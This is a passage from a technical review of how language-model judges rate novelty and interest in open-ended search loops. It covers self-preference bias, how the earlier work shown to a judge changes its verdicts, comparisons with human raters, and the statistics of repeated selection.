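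Which judges are on a panel still matters when candidates come from several families. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel on 18.5% of pairs. Replacing the balanced panel with the Gemma judge alone changed the result on 58.3%, mainly because that judge tended to pick whichever answer came first. A badly chosen member can therefore add a new bias while diluting another. Pombal and colleagues credit the benefit of panels mostly to accurate judges and partly to family diversity. Their regression doesn't support this, because it predicts the average self-preference of a panel's individual members, not the self-preference of their joint vote.

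Alternatively, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the bias, γ or λ, from human ratings and subtracting it from the judge's scores. To correct a shared taste in the same way, a developer would need to estimate τ from human-written and model-written candidates that people had rated for novelty. The developer would also need to update the estimate whenever the prompt changed, since changing the prompt alone removed most of the DeepSeek judge's bias.

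### When one model writes every candidate

Many loops have only one generator. If the judge adds the same bonus to everything that generator writes, the bonus can't change which candidate ranks first. The bonus does matter when the loop uses a fixed cutoff or a Yes/No filter, because more weak candidates pass. It also matters when the archive includes tasks written by people, which get no bonus. Choosing a judge from a different model family than the generator, as OMNI-EPIC did, is an easy way to avoid the part of the bonus that comes from self-preference or family preference.

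The bonus probably differs between candidates, even when one model wrote them all. If familiarity drives it, the generator's most typical ideas get the largest bonus and beat its more unusual ones. The winners then become parents, so a small preference could grow over generations. A judge from another family may find the generator's habits less familiar, but it would still share any preference for narrow, specific ideas.

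In all of these experiments, judges rated fixed sets of outputs, so their choices never affected what the generator produced next. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make models trained on a judge's verdicts stop improving and degenerate sooner, but they did not train any. A developer could test for this in a running loop by having people and judges from several model families rate a sample of each generation's outputs. If the original judge's scores rose over time relative to the other judges' scores, that would suggest self-preference or family preference. If all the judges' scores rose relative to the human ratings, the more likely cause would be a taste the judges share, which adding more judges would not remove.

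## Tests that change which earlier work the judge sees

A candidate is novel only in relation to earlier work, so a novelty rating depends on the comparison set as well as the candidate. For example, "Place table" is a new task for an agent that has only collected wood, but not for one that has already placed a table.

A large archive doesn't fit in a prompt, so the program shows the judge an excerpt. The developer has to decide how to select the entries, how many to include, how to order them, and what labels to add, such as scores or dates. OMNI-EPIC shows the ten nearest neighbours. A replication of Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images, shows its model agents some history and a sample of the archive.

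The verdict may wrongly change when the program only rearranges the excerpt or pads it with irrelevant entries. It may also wrongly stay the same when the program adds a near-copy of the candidate, which should make the candidate look less novel.

### Five related abstracts

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht and colleagues gave judges five abstracts of related papers along with each idea. A model identified up to three contributions in the idea and wrote five search queries about them. The judge received the most relevant abstract for each query. The search covered only papers up to March 2025, about six months before the conference deadline, to avoid returning a preprint of the idea itself.

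The table shows how often each judge chose the human-written idea over the model-written one, in percent, with ties worth half.

| Judge | No related papers | Five abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 82.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are statistically significant. If ties count as failures, Opus 4.5 gained about 16 points, the most of any judge, partly because it tied on fewer pairs. The prompt was also changed to ask about originality "in relation to the provided related work", so some of the effect may come from the wording.

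A judge's score can stay nearly constant while many of its verdicts change. GPT-5.4 judged 308 single ideas, half written by people and half by Sonnet 4.5, with and without the abstracts. The published scores imply that it was right 224 times without the abstracts and 227 times with them. Adding the abstracts turned 22 correct verdicts into wrong ones, so 25 wrong verdicts must have become correct, making 47 changes in all. As with the reworded prompts, some of those changes may be random error.

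Sternlicht and colleagues read the judge's reasoning in ten of the 22 cases, choosing ones in which all three calls had agreed with one another, both with the abstracts and without them. One idea combined two ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions, tree-sliced Wasserstein distances and Sobolev integral probability metrics. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 judged the ingredients to be known but their combination to be "a genuinely new synthesis", and the human reviewers agreed. When given abstracts of papers that presented the two concepts separately, it judged the idea to be merely "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

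Matching each part of a candidate to a precedent sometimes works, and would correctly reject OMNI's compound tasks. But most ideas have known parts, so a judge that relies on this method will also reject new combinations.

The opposite error occurred with a model-written proposal to learn representations of taste and smell from images, language, sound and molecular structure. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 described it as "a broad composition of known components". With them, it judged the proposal novel because none of the five papers covered all of it, though five abstracts can't show that no other paper does. This error may be harder to avoid in a search loop, where the judge usually sees only an excerpt of the archive.

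More searching didn't clearly help. GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches scored 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Because the models also differed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

### Rated examples and longer lists

A judge may see ratings of earlier candidates as well as the candidates themselves. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate the originality of solutions to practical problems, such as traffic congestion. About half of them first saw three other solutions to the same problem, along with experts' ratings of 1, 3 and 5 out of 5. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, did the same task with and without the examples.

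The examples barely affected people's accuracy, measured by how well their ratings correlated with the earlier experts' ratings. The correlation was 0.44 without examples and 0.47 with them. The models' correlations rose from 0.60 and 0.67 to 0.74 and 0.76. Since the examples came from the same experts whose ratings defined accuracy, the models may have learned how those experts used the scale rather than how to recognise originality.

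The examples also made the models' other ratings less distinct from their originality ratings. The models scored each solution separately for cleverness, rarity and distance from everyday ideas, and with examples these scores correlated with the originality score at up to 0.99. A loop that collected ratings of several qualities this way might get almost the same score for each.

The number of candidates in a prompt can change which ones score highest. In the creativity study by Al Rabeyah and colleagues, the four judge models, from 2023 and 2024, scored the 60 uses for each object either all at once or in five groups of 12. Each group had the same mix of generators and intended levels of creativity.

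| Generator's most creative uses | Average score, 60 at once | Average score, groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.83 | 4.03 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.28 | 3.53 |
| GPT-4 | 3.30 | 3.58 |

Claude's uses led when the judges saw all 60 at once, but GPT-4o's led when they saw 12 at a time. The same reversal occurred when the judges ranked the uses instead of scoring them. The random order of the uses also differed between the two set-ups, so list size may not be the only cause.

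Al Rabeyah and colleagues also compared the judges' results with the order that the generating prompts were meant to produce. When the judges gave scores, GPT-4o's correlation with that order was 0.95 in both set-ups, but Gemini's fell from 0.95 to 0.85 with smaller groups. When the judges ranked candidates instead, Gemini's correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.85 with smaller groups. Smaller groups are therefore not reliably easier to judge. The researchers suggest that a long list helps a judge score candidates because it shows more of the range.

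### Adding a copy of the candidate

To find verdicts that fail to respond, Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, changed the earlier work and left the candidate alone. Let s(P, C) be the novelty score of paper P against a pool C of earlier papers. If someone adds a copy of P to the pool, the score should fall:

s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C)

This test needs no human ratings, because it checks only the direction of the change. Liu and Zhai applied it and similar tests to about 100 papers in each of ten areas of AI research. The table compares three of the systems they tested. The first measures the embedding distance to the nearest earlier paper, without using a language model as a judge. The second is the novelty check from The AI Scientist, a program that automates research. The third, RAG-Novelty, prompts a model for a rating from 1 to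 10. The figures are the percentage of papers whose score moved in the right direction, with no movement counted as a failure.

| Change to the earlier work | Embedding distance | AI Scientist check | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100 | 70 | 28 |
| Add a paraphrase | 99 | 73 | 26 |
| Spread a quarter of the paper's claims over other papers | 66 | 50 | 24 |
| Replace the pool with one from a distant field | 100 | 89 | 29 |
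| Remove the papers it cites | 59 | 64 | 23 |

RAG-Novelty's rating stayed the same for more than half of the papers even when the pool contained an exact copy. RAG-Novelty receives only summary statistics about the retrieved papers, whereas the AI Scientist check receives their text. The AI Scientist figures cover only three of the ten areas and come from GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, so a current model might do better.

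A judge's rating might also stay the same after a copy is added because the paper was in its training data and the judge had already given it a lower rating for that reason. Liu and Zhai couldn't rule this out, since they controlled only what the systems retrieved. This explanation is less likely to apply to a loop's judge, because a newly created archive can't have been in its training data.

Agreement with people would not have revealed the problem. In a separate test on 200 papers that reviewers had scored very high or very low for technical novelty, RAG-Novelty's ratings correlated with the reviewers' at 0.69, far higher than any other system's. When Liu and Zhai replaced each paper's retrieval summary with that of another paper chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68, so the ratings evidently depended on the paper's own title and abstract. The correlation disappeared among accepted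 papers alone, which suggests that RAG-Novelty was mostly detecting overall quality.

One system, which ranked papers through a tournament of pairwise comparisons, was too sensitive to added papers. A paper's rank fell by a similar amount whether Liu and Zhai added a copy of it, a paraphrase or an unrelated paper. Each comparison was about which paper a conference would accept, so the tournament arguably never measured novelty.

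OpenNovelty, which writes an assessment and cites the earlier papers that support it, did much better in a test on 100 papers. When the added paper was an exact copy, it always identified that paper as the reason for the lack of novelty, and it did so for at least 96% of paraphrases. When a tested paper's claims were scattered across several other papers, it found the overlap in 76% to 78% of cases. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered controls. Models can therefore use earlier work when the procedure makes them compare contributions and cite evidence.

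Real precedents are harder to find than planted copies. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the named paper to the pool changed the embedding distance in only 25% of cases, because that measure depends only on the nearest neighbour. The named paper's median rank was eighth, so an excerpt of the three nearest neighbours would have missed it in at least half the cases, and an excerpt of ten would have included it in at least half. The best excerpt size will differ in a loop with another archive and embedding model, but the result is a reason to avoid very short excerpts.

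### Surprise that ignores earlier discoveries

A program that measures surprise has the same problem if it never updates what the judge expects. AutoDiscovery proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them by running code, and rewards those whose results change a model's beliefs. Before and after each test, the model rates the hypothesis several times by choosing among five answers, from "definitely false" (0) to "definitely true" (1), and the program averages the ratings. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) counts a result as surprising if the average moves by at least 0.3.

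Suppose the average is 0.5 before the test and 0.9 after it. The shift of 0.4 counts as a surprise. But if including similar findings from earlier in the run would have raised the starting average to 0.7, the shift would be only 0.2 and the result would not count as surprising. The original AutoDiscovery leaves those findings out, so it can reward nearly the same discovery repeatedly.

Agarwal and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its initial belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to 53.3, or by about 37%. They call the surprises that disappeared spurious. The 37% is a net change, since about 54% of the original surprises disappeared and new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared. The earlier findings therefore sometimes moved the model's belief away from the eventual result.

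A check with experts gave lower figures. They thought earlier findings would have been informative about 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (30%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). They saw only five earlier findings for each hypothesis, which may explain part of the gap.

Showing more earlier findings did not always help. In longer runs of 800 hypotheses, showing all of them left about 23 more surprises than showing the nearest 25, and used more than eight times as many tokens. Showing five worked about as well as showing 25, but showing one or 50 worked less well. These comparisons treat fewer surprises as better, which is reasonable only if the earlier findings bring the model closer to the truth.

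When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the reward to use the updated beliefs but changed nothing else, the program found almost the same number of results that were surprising in light of earlier ones. It still chose at random among hypotheses it had already written. The number rose by about 31% when they also removed duplicates, skipped hypotheses that earlier findings strongly affected, and favoured those least similar to past ones. The same model and the same kind of 25-finding excerpt were used both to guide the search and to measure its success, so people might see a smaller improvement.

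### Judges that keep to their own definitions

Judges can also keep their verdicts after reading new information. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models that decide whether a user's request is safe. When they added explanations of regional slang or events to requests in four languages, the judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the explanations did not change the correct answer and many of the original verdicts were right.

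Changing the definition of "unsafe" gave clearer evidence. One new definition made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even in neutral information. The judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. They changed more than twice as many verdicts when Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but renamed the two answers "1" and "2" than they had under the new definitions.

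The judges had therefore understood the new rules better than their safety verdicts suggested. Training gives models a strong sense of what "unsafe" means and probably a weaker sense of "novel", so the effect may be smaller in an open-ended loop. A developer could check this by replacing "novel" and "not novel" with neutral labels and defining them in the prompt.

### Novelty checks in two search programs

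*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a program that evolves computer code and compares the embedding of each new version with those already in its part of the archive. If the highest similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, and only then, a language model decides whether the new version is meaningfully different.

The test problem was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Rejecting every candidate with an embedding similarity score above 0.95 gave much better results than having no filter, and adding the model judge brought only "marginal improvements". The judge reviews only candidates above that threshold, so it can restore a useful variant that the filter would have rejected, but it cannot catch a duplicate that scores lower because its code looks different. The test also measured the quality of the solutions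 rather than the accuracy of the novelty verdicts, so it is weak evidence about a judge that reviews every candidate.

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) searches for recommendations that pair an item, such as a company to acquire, with a written reason for choosing it. GPT-5.6 Terra compares every new pair with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. If the model calls the pair novel, the pair enters the archive at once. Otherwise, the pair replaces its nearest neighbour only if it beats that neighbour in a comparison of quality.

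In the quality comparison, the program shuffles the two entries and hides their scores and which one is new, so the judge can't favour an entry because of its label. The novelty check lacks this protection because the judge has to know which entry is new. If the judge wrongly calls a candidate novel, the candidate skips the quality comparison.

Ishida and colleagues ran 1,000 evaluations per method with five random seeds, and report that the full method usually built the largest archive. Archive size is an ambiguous measure of success because a candidate can make the archive larger only if the judge calls it novel, so a judge that misses duplicates will also build a large archive. An independent measure of diversity is needed to tell whether a large archive contains varied work or many duplicates.

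### Presentation choices that remain untested

None of these studies kept the same archive entries in a novelty prompt and changed only their order, or only whether they had labels such as scores, dates, or "success" and "failure". Laverghetta and colleagues added rated examples but did not test the same examples without ratings, so the effect of the ratings is unknown. Agarwal and colleagues varied the number of earlier findings when testing surprise, but Sternlicht and colleagues, who tested novelty, always used five abstracts. It is also unclear whether ratings change when the candidate comes before rather than after the excerpt, or when the judge reads full entries rather than summaries.

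A developer could test several of these choices on candidates from a finished run. Shuffling the excerpt and removing its labels should change few verdicts beyond those that change when the same prompt is repeated. Adding a paraphrase of the candidate to the excerpt should turn nearly every "novel" into "not novel". Both tests are necessary because a judge that always answered "novel" would pass the shuffling test.

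## How the ratings compare with people's own disagreement

A language model can give the same ratings when the order or wording changes and still be wrong about what is interesting. Checking for this requires an outside standard, which some research judgements have. *rTaste* (2026) had AI agents propose inexpensive experiments based on a recent paper, then compared the agents' expectations with the outcome of every proposal. The agents were worse at judging their experiments than at proposing them. Interest has no such outcome, so the standard has to be people's opinions, which differ from person to person.

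Only part of that disagreement comes from error. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded pairs of AI safety researchers discussing research proposals they had scored differently. In about a third of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know of relevant earlier work. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, or gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. More careful reading wouldn't remove those differences. If two researchers prefer different proposals, any judge must disagree with one of them. Two models that rank candidates differently may also have different tastes, and neither need be mistaken.

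### The highest correlation to expect

The attenuation formula from psychological testing gives the highest correlation that two raters can show when their ratings are imperfectly reliable:

highest observable correlation = √(R₁ × R₂)

The correlation between two raters can't exceed √(R₁ × R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities. Suppose people's ratings of the same candidates correlate with one another at 0.50, and a judge's repeated ratings correlate at 0.90. Even if the judge captures everything people's opinions have in common, its correlation with any one person can't exceed √(0.50 × 0.90), or 0.67. The average of ten people's ratings has a reliability of 0.91 by the Spearman–Brown formula, so the same judge could reach a correlation of 0.90 with that average.

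The formula assumes that the two raters' errors are independent. If people and the judge both overrate long candidates, the correlation between their ratings can exceed the limit. The calculation also treats every difference between people's ratings as noise, including differences of taste.

### Mathematics problems

*A Matter of Interest*, by Shubhra Mishra, Yuka Machino and colleagues, is the most direct comparison that explicitly concerns interestingness. It compares 12 language models with two groups of people. The first group was 63 crowdworkers with college mathematics experience. Each rated ten of 18 problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each for at least a minute. The problems were eight from American school contests, a hand-written variant of each, and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?". The second group was 48 contestants at the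 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, who also said which features make a problem interesting.

The models usually rated each problem 20 times. Their average ratings correlated with the crowdworkers' averages at between 0.69 and 0.88, and Mistral's models did best. Mishra and colleagues repeatedly split the crowdworkers into two halves, found that the halves correlated at about 0.85, and treated this as the ceiling. The best model exceeded it, which is possible because each half contains only half the raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the whole group's average has a reliability of about 0.92, so a perfectly consistent judge could reach a correlation of 0.96. All of these figures are rough because there were so few problems, and the problems were deliberately varied, which makes high correlations easier to get.

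A model that predicts the crowd's average rating well can still be a poor guide to what one reader will enjoy, because its agreement with individuals would be much lower. About 30 people rated each contest problem, which implies that one person's rating has a reliability of roughly 0.27 and that any judge's ratings could correlate with that person's at no more than 0.52.

The models also failed to reproduce the spread of people's ratings. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B, a small model, was 12.4 points from the human ratings, GPT-5 was 21.2 and OpenAI's o3 was 21.9. The distance also includes differences in average rating, so spread doesn't account for all of the gap.

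Sampling one model repeatedly mostly gives the same opinion. The Olympiad contestants used the full range of answers about how much each feature mattered, while most models, sampled 50 times, chose only one or two answers per feature. Mistral 7B's closer match to the human ratings is partly due to randomness, since its distance from them rose to 19.0 when the researchers lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3. Pooling different models worked better. The best pool, three Mistral models and o3, was 9.1 points from the human ratings, about the same as the distance between two halves of the human group, but pairing GPT-5 with o3 left the distance at 20.6.

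Models' interest ratings also followed their difficulty ratings more closely than people's did. On average, a person's difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variance in that person's interest ratings. For most models the figure was above 80%, and for o3 it was 96%. Some of this gap may be statistical, because each person rated a problem once, while the models' figures appear to use averages of repeated answers, which are less noisy. But if the gap is real, a loop that asks such a model for interesting problems will mostly get hard ones.

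A smaller follow-up used model-written problems, which is closer to what a loop does. Three of the models wrote 90 problems, the researchers removed the invalid ones, and 30 new crowdworkers rated problems from those that remained. The model that best predicted these ratings, GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of only 0.34 with them, which was not statistically significant. Models that had agreed well with people about human-written problems did no better than the others on model-written ones. The p-value implies a sample of about 24 problems, and these may have differed less in interest than the first set did, which would limit the correlation any judge could reach. Even so, a judge's high correlation with people on human-written problems is little assurance that it will rate a generator's output well.

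### A judge that matches the experts

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result for model judges. The paper describes a database of condensed findings from AI papers that helps models propose research ideas. To check the judges, three experts scored 72 ideas on six qualities, including importance and two kinds of novelty, without knowing which system had produced each idea. Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. Its correlation was at least as high as the experts' own on every quality except soundness. Weaker models agreed less with the experts, and Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest correlation, at 0.43.

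The difference of 0.02 is far too small to put Astra ahead, because with 72 ideas, a correlation of this size on a single quality is uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction. How good 0.59 is also depends on which human scores Astra's ratings were compared with. If they were compared with each expert's scores separately, Astra did about as well as another expert would, and a perfectly consistent judge could have reached at most 0.75. If they were compared with the average of the three experts' scores, a fourth expert would be expected to reach 0.67 and a perfect judge 0.89, so Astra did somewhat worse than an expert would.

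The 72 ideas came from six systems, and Liu and colleagues did not rewrite them in a common format. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect a shared preference for well-developed proposals. In another experiment, the researchers expanded short descriptions into full research plans without changing the core ideas. Two judges, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored the expanded versions higher for soundness and for novelty relative to the literature, but not consistently higher for contribution or importance.

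### Judges that barely beat chance

*TASTE* produced a very different result. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in answer to 45 questions, such as why defences that score well on a benchmark fail in practice. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

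The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Guessing would average 50%, but on 92 pairs it could score anywhere from about 40% to 60%, and the other models were all within that range. Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 77% by comparing the preferred choices with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who made those choices. If those researchers were as accurate as that person, 77% agreement implies that each chose the better proposal about 87% of the time. A judge that always chose the better proposal would then match that person's choices about 87% of the time.

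In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models and reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two others scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). A score slightly below 50% on so few pairs could be bad luck, so it doesn't show that a model systematically prefers the worse proposal. But the rerun provides no evidence that newer models have closed the gap.

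On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 reasoned briefly and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 scored 48% at low effort and improved with more reasoning, but it was the only model that did so both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

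### Why the two results differ

| Study | Candidates | People | Agreement between people | Best judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Matter of Interest* | 18 human-written mathematics problems | 63 crowdworkers | 0.85 (half-group averages) | 0.88 (averages) |
| *InsightPro* | 72 model-written research ideas | 3 experts | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| *TASTE* | 92 pairs of model-written proposals | 10 researchers | 77% of pairs | 60% of pairs |

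The candidates are a more likely cause of the difference than the age of the judges, because GPT-6.2 Astra is a later version of the model that did well in *InsightPro*. Liu and colleagues took ideas from six systems of varying quality. The *TASTE* proposals all came from one procedure, in which Opus 4.6 also graded drafts and discarded the weaker ones over several rounds. This removed many of the differences that a model can detect, so those that remained were more likely to be ones only people could detect. Any search loop that filters candidates with a judge does the same, so the judge may agree with people less about the remaining candidates than about the original batch.

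The labels also differ, because the *InsightPro* experts scored named qualities separately, whereas a *TASTE* preference combines several qualities into one verdict. Researchers disagreed about how to combine them, and a model may assess each quality much as an expert does but weigh them differently. Weighting can't be the whole explanation, though, because experts and model judges also disagreed about research questions in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge*, where the comparison concerned a single quality.

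Part of the failure was specific to this test, which showed the models the question that had prompted each proposal. The models gave too much credit for answering it, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The models also changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 points when the proposals swapped places.

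Filtering the pairs raised the human score too. Before discussion, and regardless of confidence, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs of proposals for the same question. A model couldn't have done much better than chance on pairs like those, because there was hardly any shared human preference to match. The 77% applies to pairs where at least one person saw a clear winner. Most comparisons between a new candidate and similar items in an archive are probably less clear.

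### One verdict at a time

A loop acts on single verdicts, not on a correlation. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a judge whose ratings correlate with an expert's at 0.59 puts about 70% of randomly chosen pairs in the same order as the expert. Fewer than four in ten of the candidates in the judge's top tenth would also be in the expert's top tenth. A second expert, whose ratings correlate with the first's at 0.57, would do no better. Replacing the judge with a person would therefore not make single verdicts much more reliable, although it might change which mistakes recur.

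Correlations also don't reflect differences in strictness. In *InsightPro*, ideas produced by several Astra agents working together averaged 4.18 out of 5 for importance when Astra judged them and 3.26 when Opus 5.5 did. With a cutoff of 4, most of these ideas would pass if Astra were the judge, but few would if Opus 5.5 were. Astra also wrote all 72 ideas in the expert study, so if it had overrated each of them by the same amount, its correlation with the experts would not have changed.

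An average score can also hide disagreement. Suppose ten people rate two candidates out of 100. All ten give the first candidate 50, while four give the second 95 and six give it 20. Both average 50. A judge that gave each candidate 50 on every call would match the human averages exactly, and a loop with a cutoff of 60 would discard both, including the one that four of the ten people found fascinating. Differences in scores across a varied pool of models might identify such candidates, but only if the models' scores differ on the same candidates that divide people.

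## What the mathematics of selection predicts over many generations

One wrong verdict can affect many later generations. How much harm it does depends largely on whether the judge's errors are random or lean the same way every time, and simple models of selection can treat these two cases separately. The worked examples below use invented numbers and ideal conditions, so they show the direction and rough size of an effect but don't predict how any real loop will behave.

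### One round of selection

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models programs that rewrite their own instructions, score each rewrite on a small test and keep the best one if it beats the current version. The mathematics doesn't depend on what the scores measure, so it also applies to a judge that scores how interesting candidates are. It assumes that the candidates' true qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that each score adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation e.

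The share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences is then s² / (s² + e²). If a candidate scores above the average of its generation, the same share of its lead is real, on average:

true advantage = measured advantage × s² / (s² + e²)

If true quality and rating error each have a standard deviation of 1 (s = e = 1), scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated of four candidates scores on average 1.46 above the mean. Half of the variance in scores comes from differences in true quality, so that candidate's true quality is on average only 0.73 above the mean. Averaging five ratings with independent errors cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.2 and recovers most of the improvement lost to rating error.

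| Judge | Winner looks better by | Winner is better by |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per candidate | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| Average of five ratings | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| Perfect rating | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Breeders of plants and animals use the same formula. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives it as R = Sh², where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is heritability and R is the improvement in the next generation. In breeding, R is smaller than S because parents don't pass on all of their advantage, whereas in Hu and Tang's case the shortfall comes from errors in the rating. A search loop can have both losses. If children inherit half of a parent's true advantage, the 0.73 becomes about 0.36 in the next generation.

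Dividing 0.73 by 1.03 gives 0.71, which is also the correlation between measured and true quality in the example. In this mathematical model, the share of the possible gain that a judge captures always equals that correlation. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports results for a real judge, GPT-5, which scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.27. The mathematical model therefore predicts that choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest would capture 27% of the possible gain, but it captured 21%. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, because GPT-5 gave two answers the same score in 67% of comparisons.

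The correlation over the whole data set was 0.47, largely because GPT-5's scores reflected which prompts had good answers in general. This is another case where results on a varied test set overstate how well a judge can choose between similar candidates, although Landesberg measured general quality, not interest.

The model can also be used to decide how to divide a fixed number of judge calls between new candidates and repeated ratings. Rating 16 candidates once each gives a winner that is 1.25 better than average, while rating four candidates four times each gives one that is 0.92 better. In this example, it is therefore better to rate more candidates, provided they are easy to produce. However, the winner's score is then more misleading, because the winner of 16 appears to be 2.50 better than average when it is actually 1.25 better.

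Real judges may be noisier for some candidates than for others, as the chart scores of Zhao and colleagues suggested. A candidate whose true score is two points below a cutoff passes 2.3% of the time if the judge's error has a standard deviation of 1, and 16% of the time if the standard deviation is 2. A judge that is noisier for weak candidates will therefore pass more of them than the formula predicts.

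### Accepted changes that make things worse

The winner's curse is the gap between the winner's measured advantage and its true one, which is 0.73 in the example with one rating. The judge's errors average zero over all the candidates, but the winner is usually one the judge overrated. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) gives a practical example, in which scores fell by 5–7% when researchers re-tested code-writing pipelines five times each.

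When the program overestimates a real improvement, quality still rises. Errors do more harm when most of the proposed changes lower quality, as they did in Hu and Tang's runs after the first rewrite. Suppose a proposed change lowers quality by one unit, and the error in comparing it with the current version has a standard deviation of one unit. The change looks like an improvement only if the error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53, so the program records an average gain of 0.53 while quality falls by 1.

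If the program tries four such changes per generation, with independent errors, at least one looks like an improvement in about half of the generations. Over 20 generations, the program would accept about ten changes and record a total gain of about 5.9 units, while true quality fell by ten. Hu and Tang prove more generally that if every proposal is equally harmful and each comparison uses fresh test questions, quality drifts down while every accepted change is measured as a gain. Trying more candidates helps when they differ in quality, but here they are all equally harmful, so it only creates more chances for one to look good.

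One remedy is to demand a larger measured gain. If proposals change quality by μ on average, and μ is negative, the best cutoff for a single decision with independent errors is:

measured gain > −μe² / s²

With μ = −1 and both s and e equal to 1, the cutoff is 1. A change that measures +0.5 is 1.5 better than the average proposal. On average, half of that lead is real, so the change's expected true effect is −1 + 0.75, or −0.25, and the program should reject it. If the true effects vary less, with s = 0.5, the cutoff rises to 4. A developer has to know μ, s and e to use the rule. The rule also doesn't account for how accepting a change affects later decisions.

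### How much of an archive is interesting

Many loops keep every candidate that passes a Yes/No filter instead of choosing one winner. Suppose that 10% of candidates are interesting and that the judge misclassifies 20% of the interesting candidates and 20% of the dull ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, the judge keeps 80 of the 100 interesting ones and 180 of the 900 dull ones. Only 31% of the kept candidates are interesting, although the judge was right about 80% of all candidates. Taking the majority of three votes with independent errors would lower the error rate to 10.4%. The filter would then keep about 90 interesting candidates and 94 dull ones, which raises the interesting share to 49%.

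Independence is a strong assumption. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The majority vote was right on 72% of items, while independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%.

If such a correlation makes the three votes identical on a random 39% of candidates and leaves them independent on the rest, the majority is wrong 14% of the time, and 40% of the archive is interesting instead of 49%. Three calls to the same model probably share even more of their errors.

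The 31% stays constant over the generations if 10% of the generator's candidates are still interesting and the judge's error rates don't change. The number of dull entries grows, but their proportion stays the same. This would be true of a generator that ignored the archive. But when parents come from the archive, the judge's past mistakes affect the quality of new candidates.

One possible generator, A, produces interesting children 30% of the time from interesting parents and 5% of the time from dull ones. Another, B, does so 20% and 2% of the time. Each loop starts with 10% of candidates interesting, uses the judge that errs 20% of the time, and draws parents at random from the candidates kept in the previous generation.

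| Generation | Interesting share of kept candidates, Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 37% | 25% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% |
| Long run | 43% | 18% |

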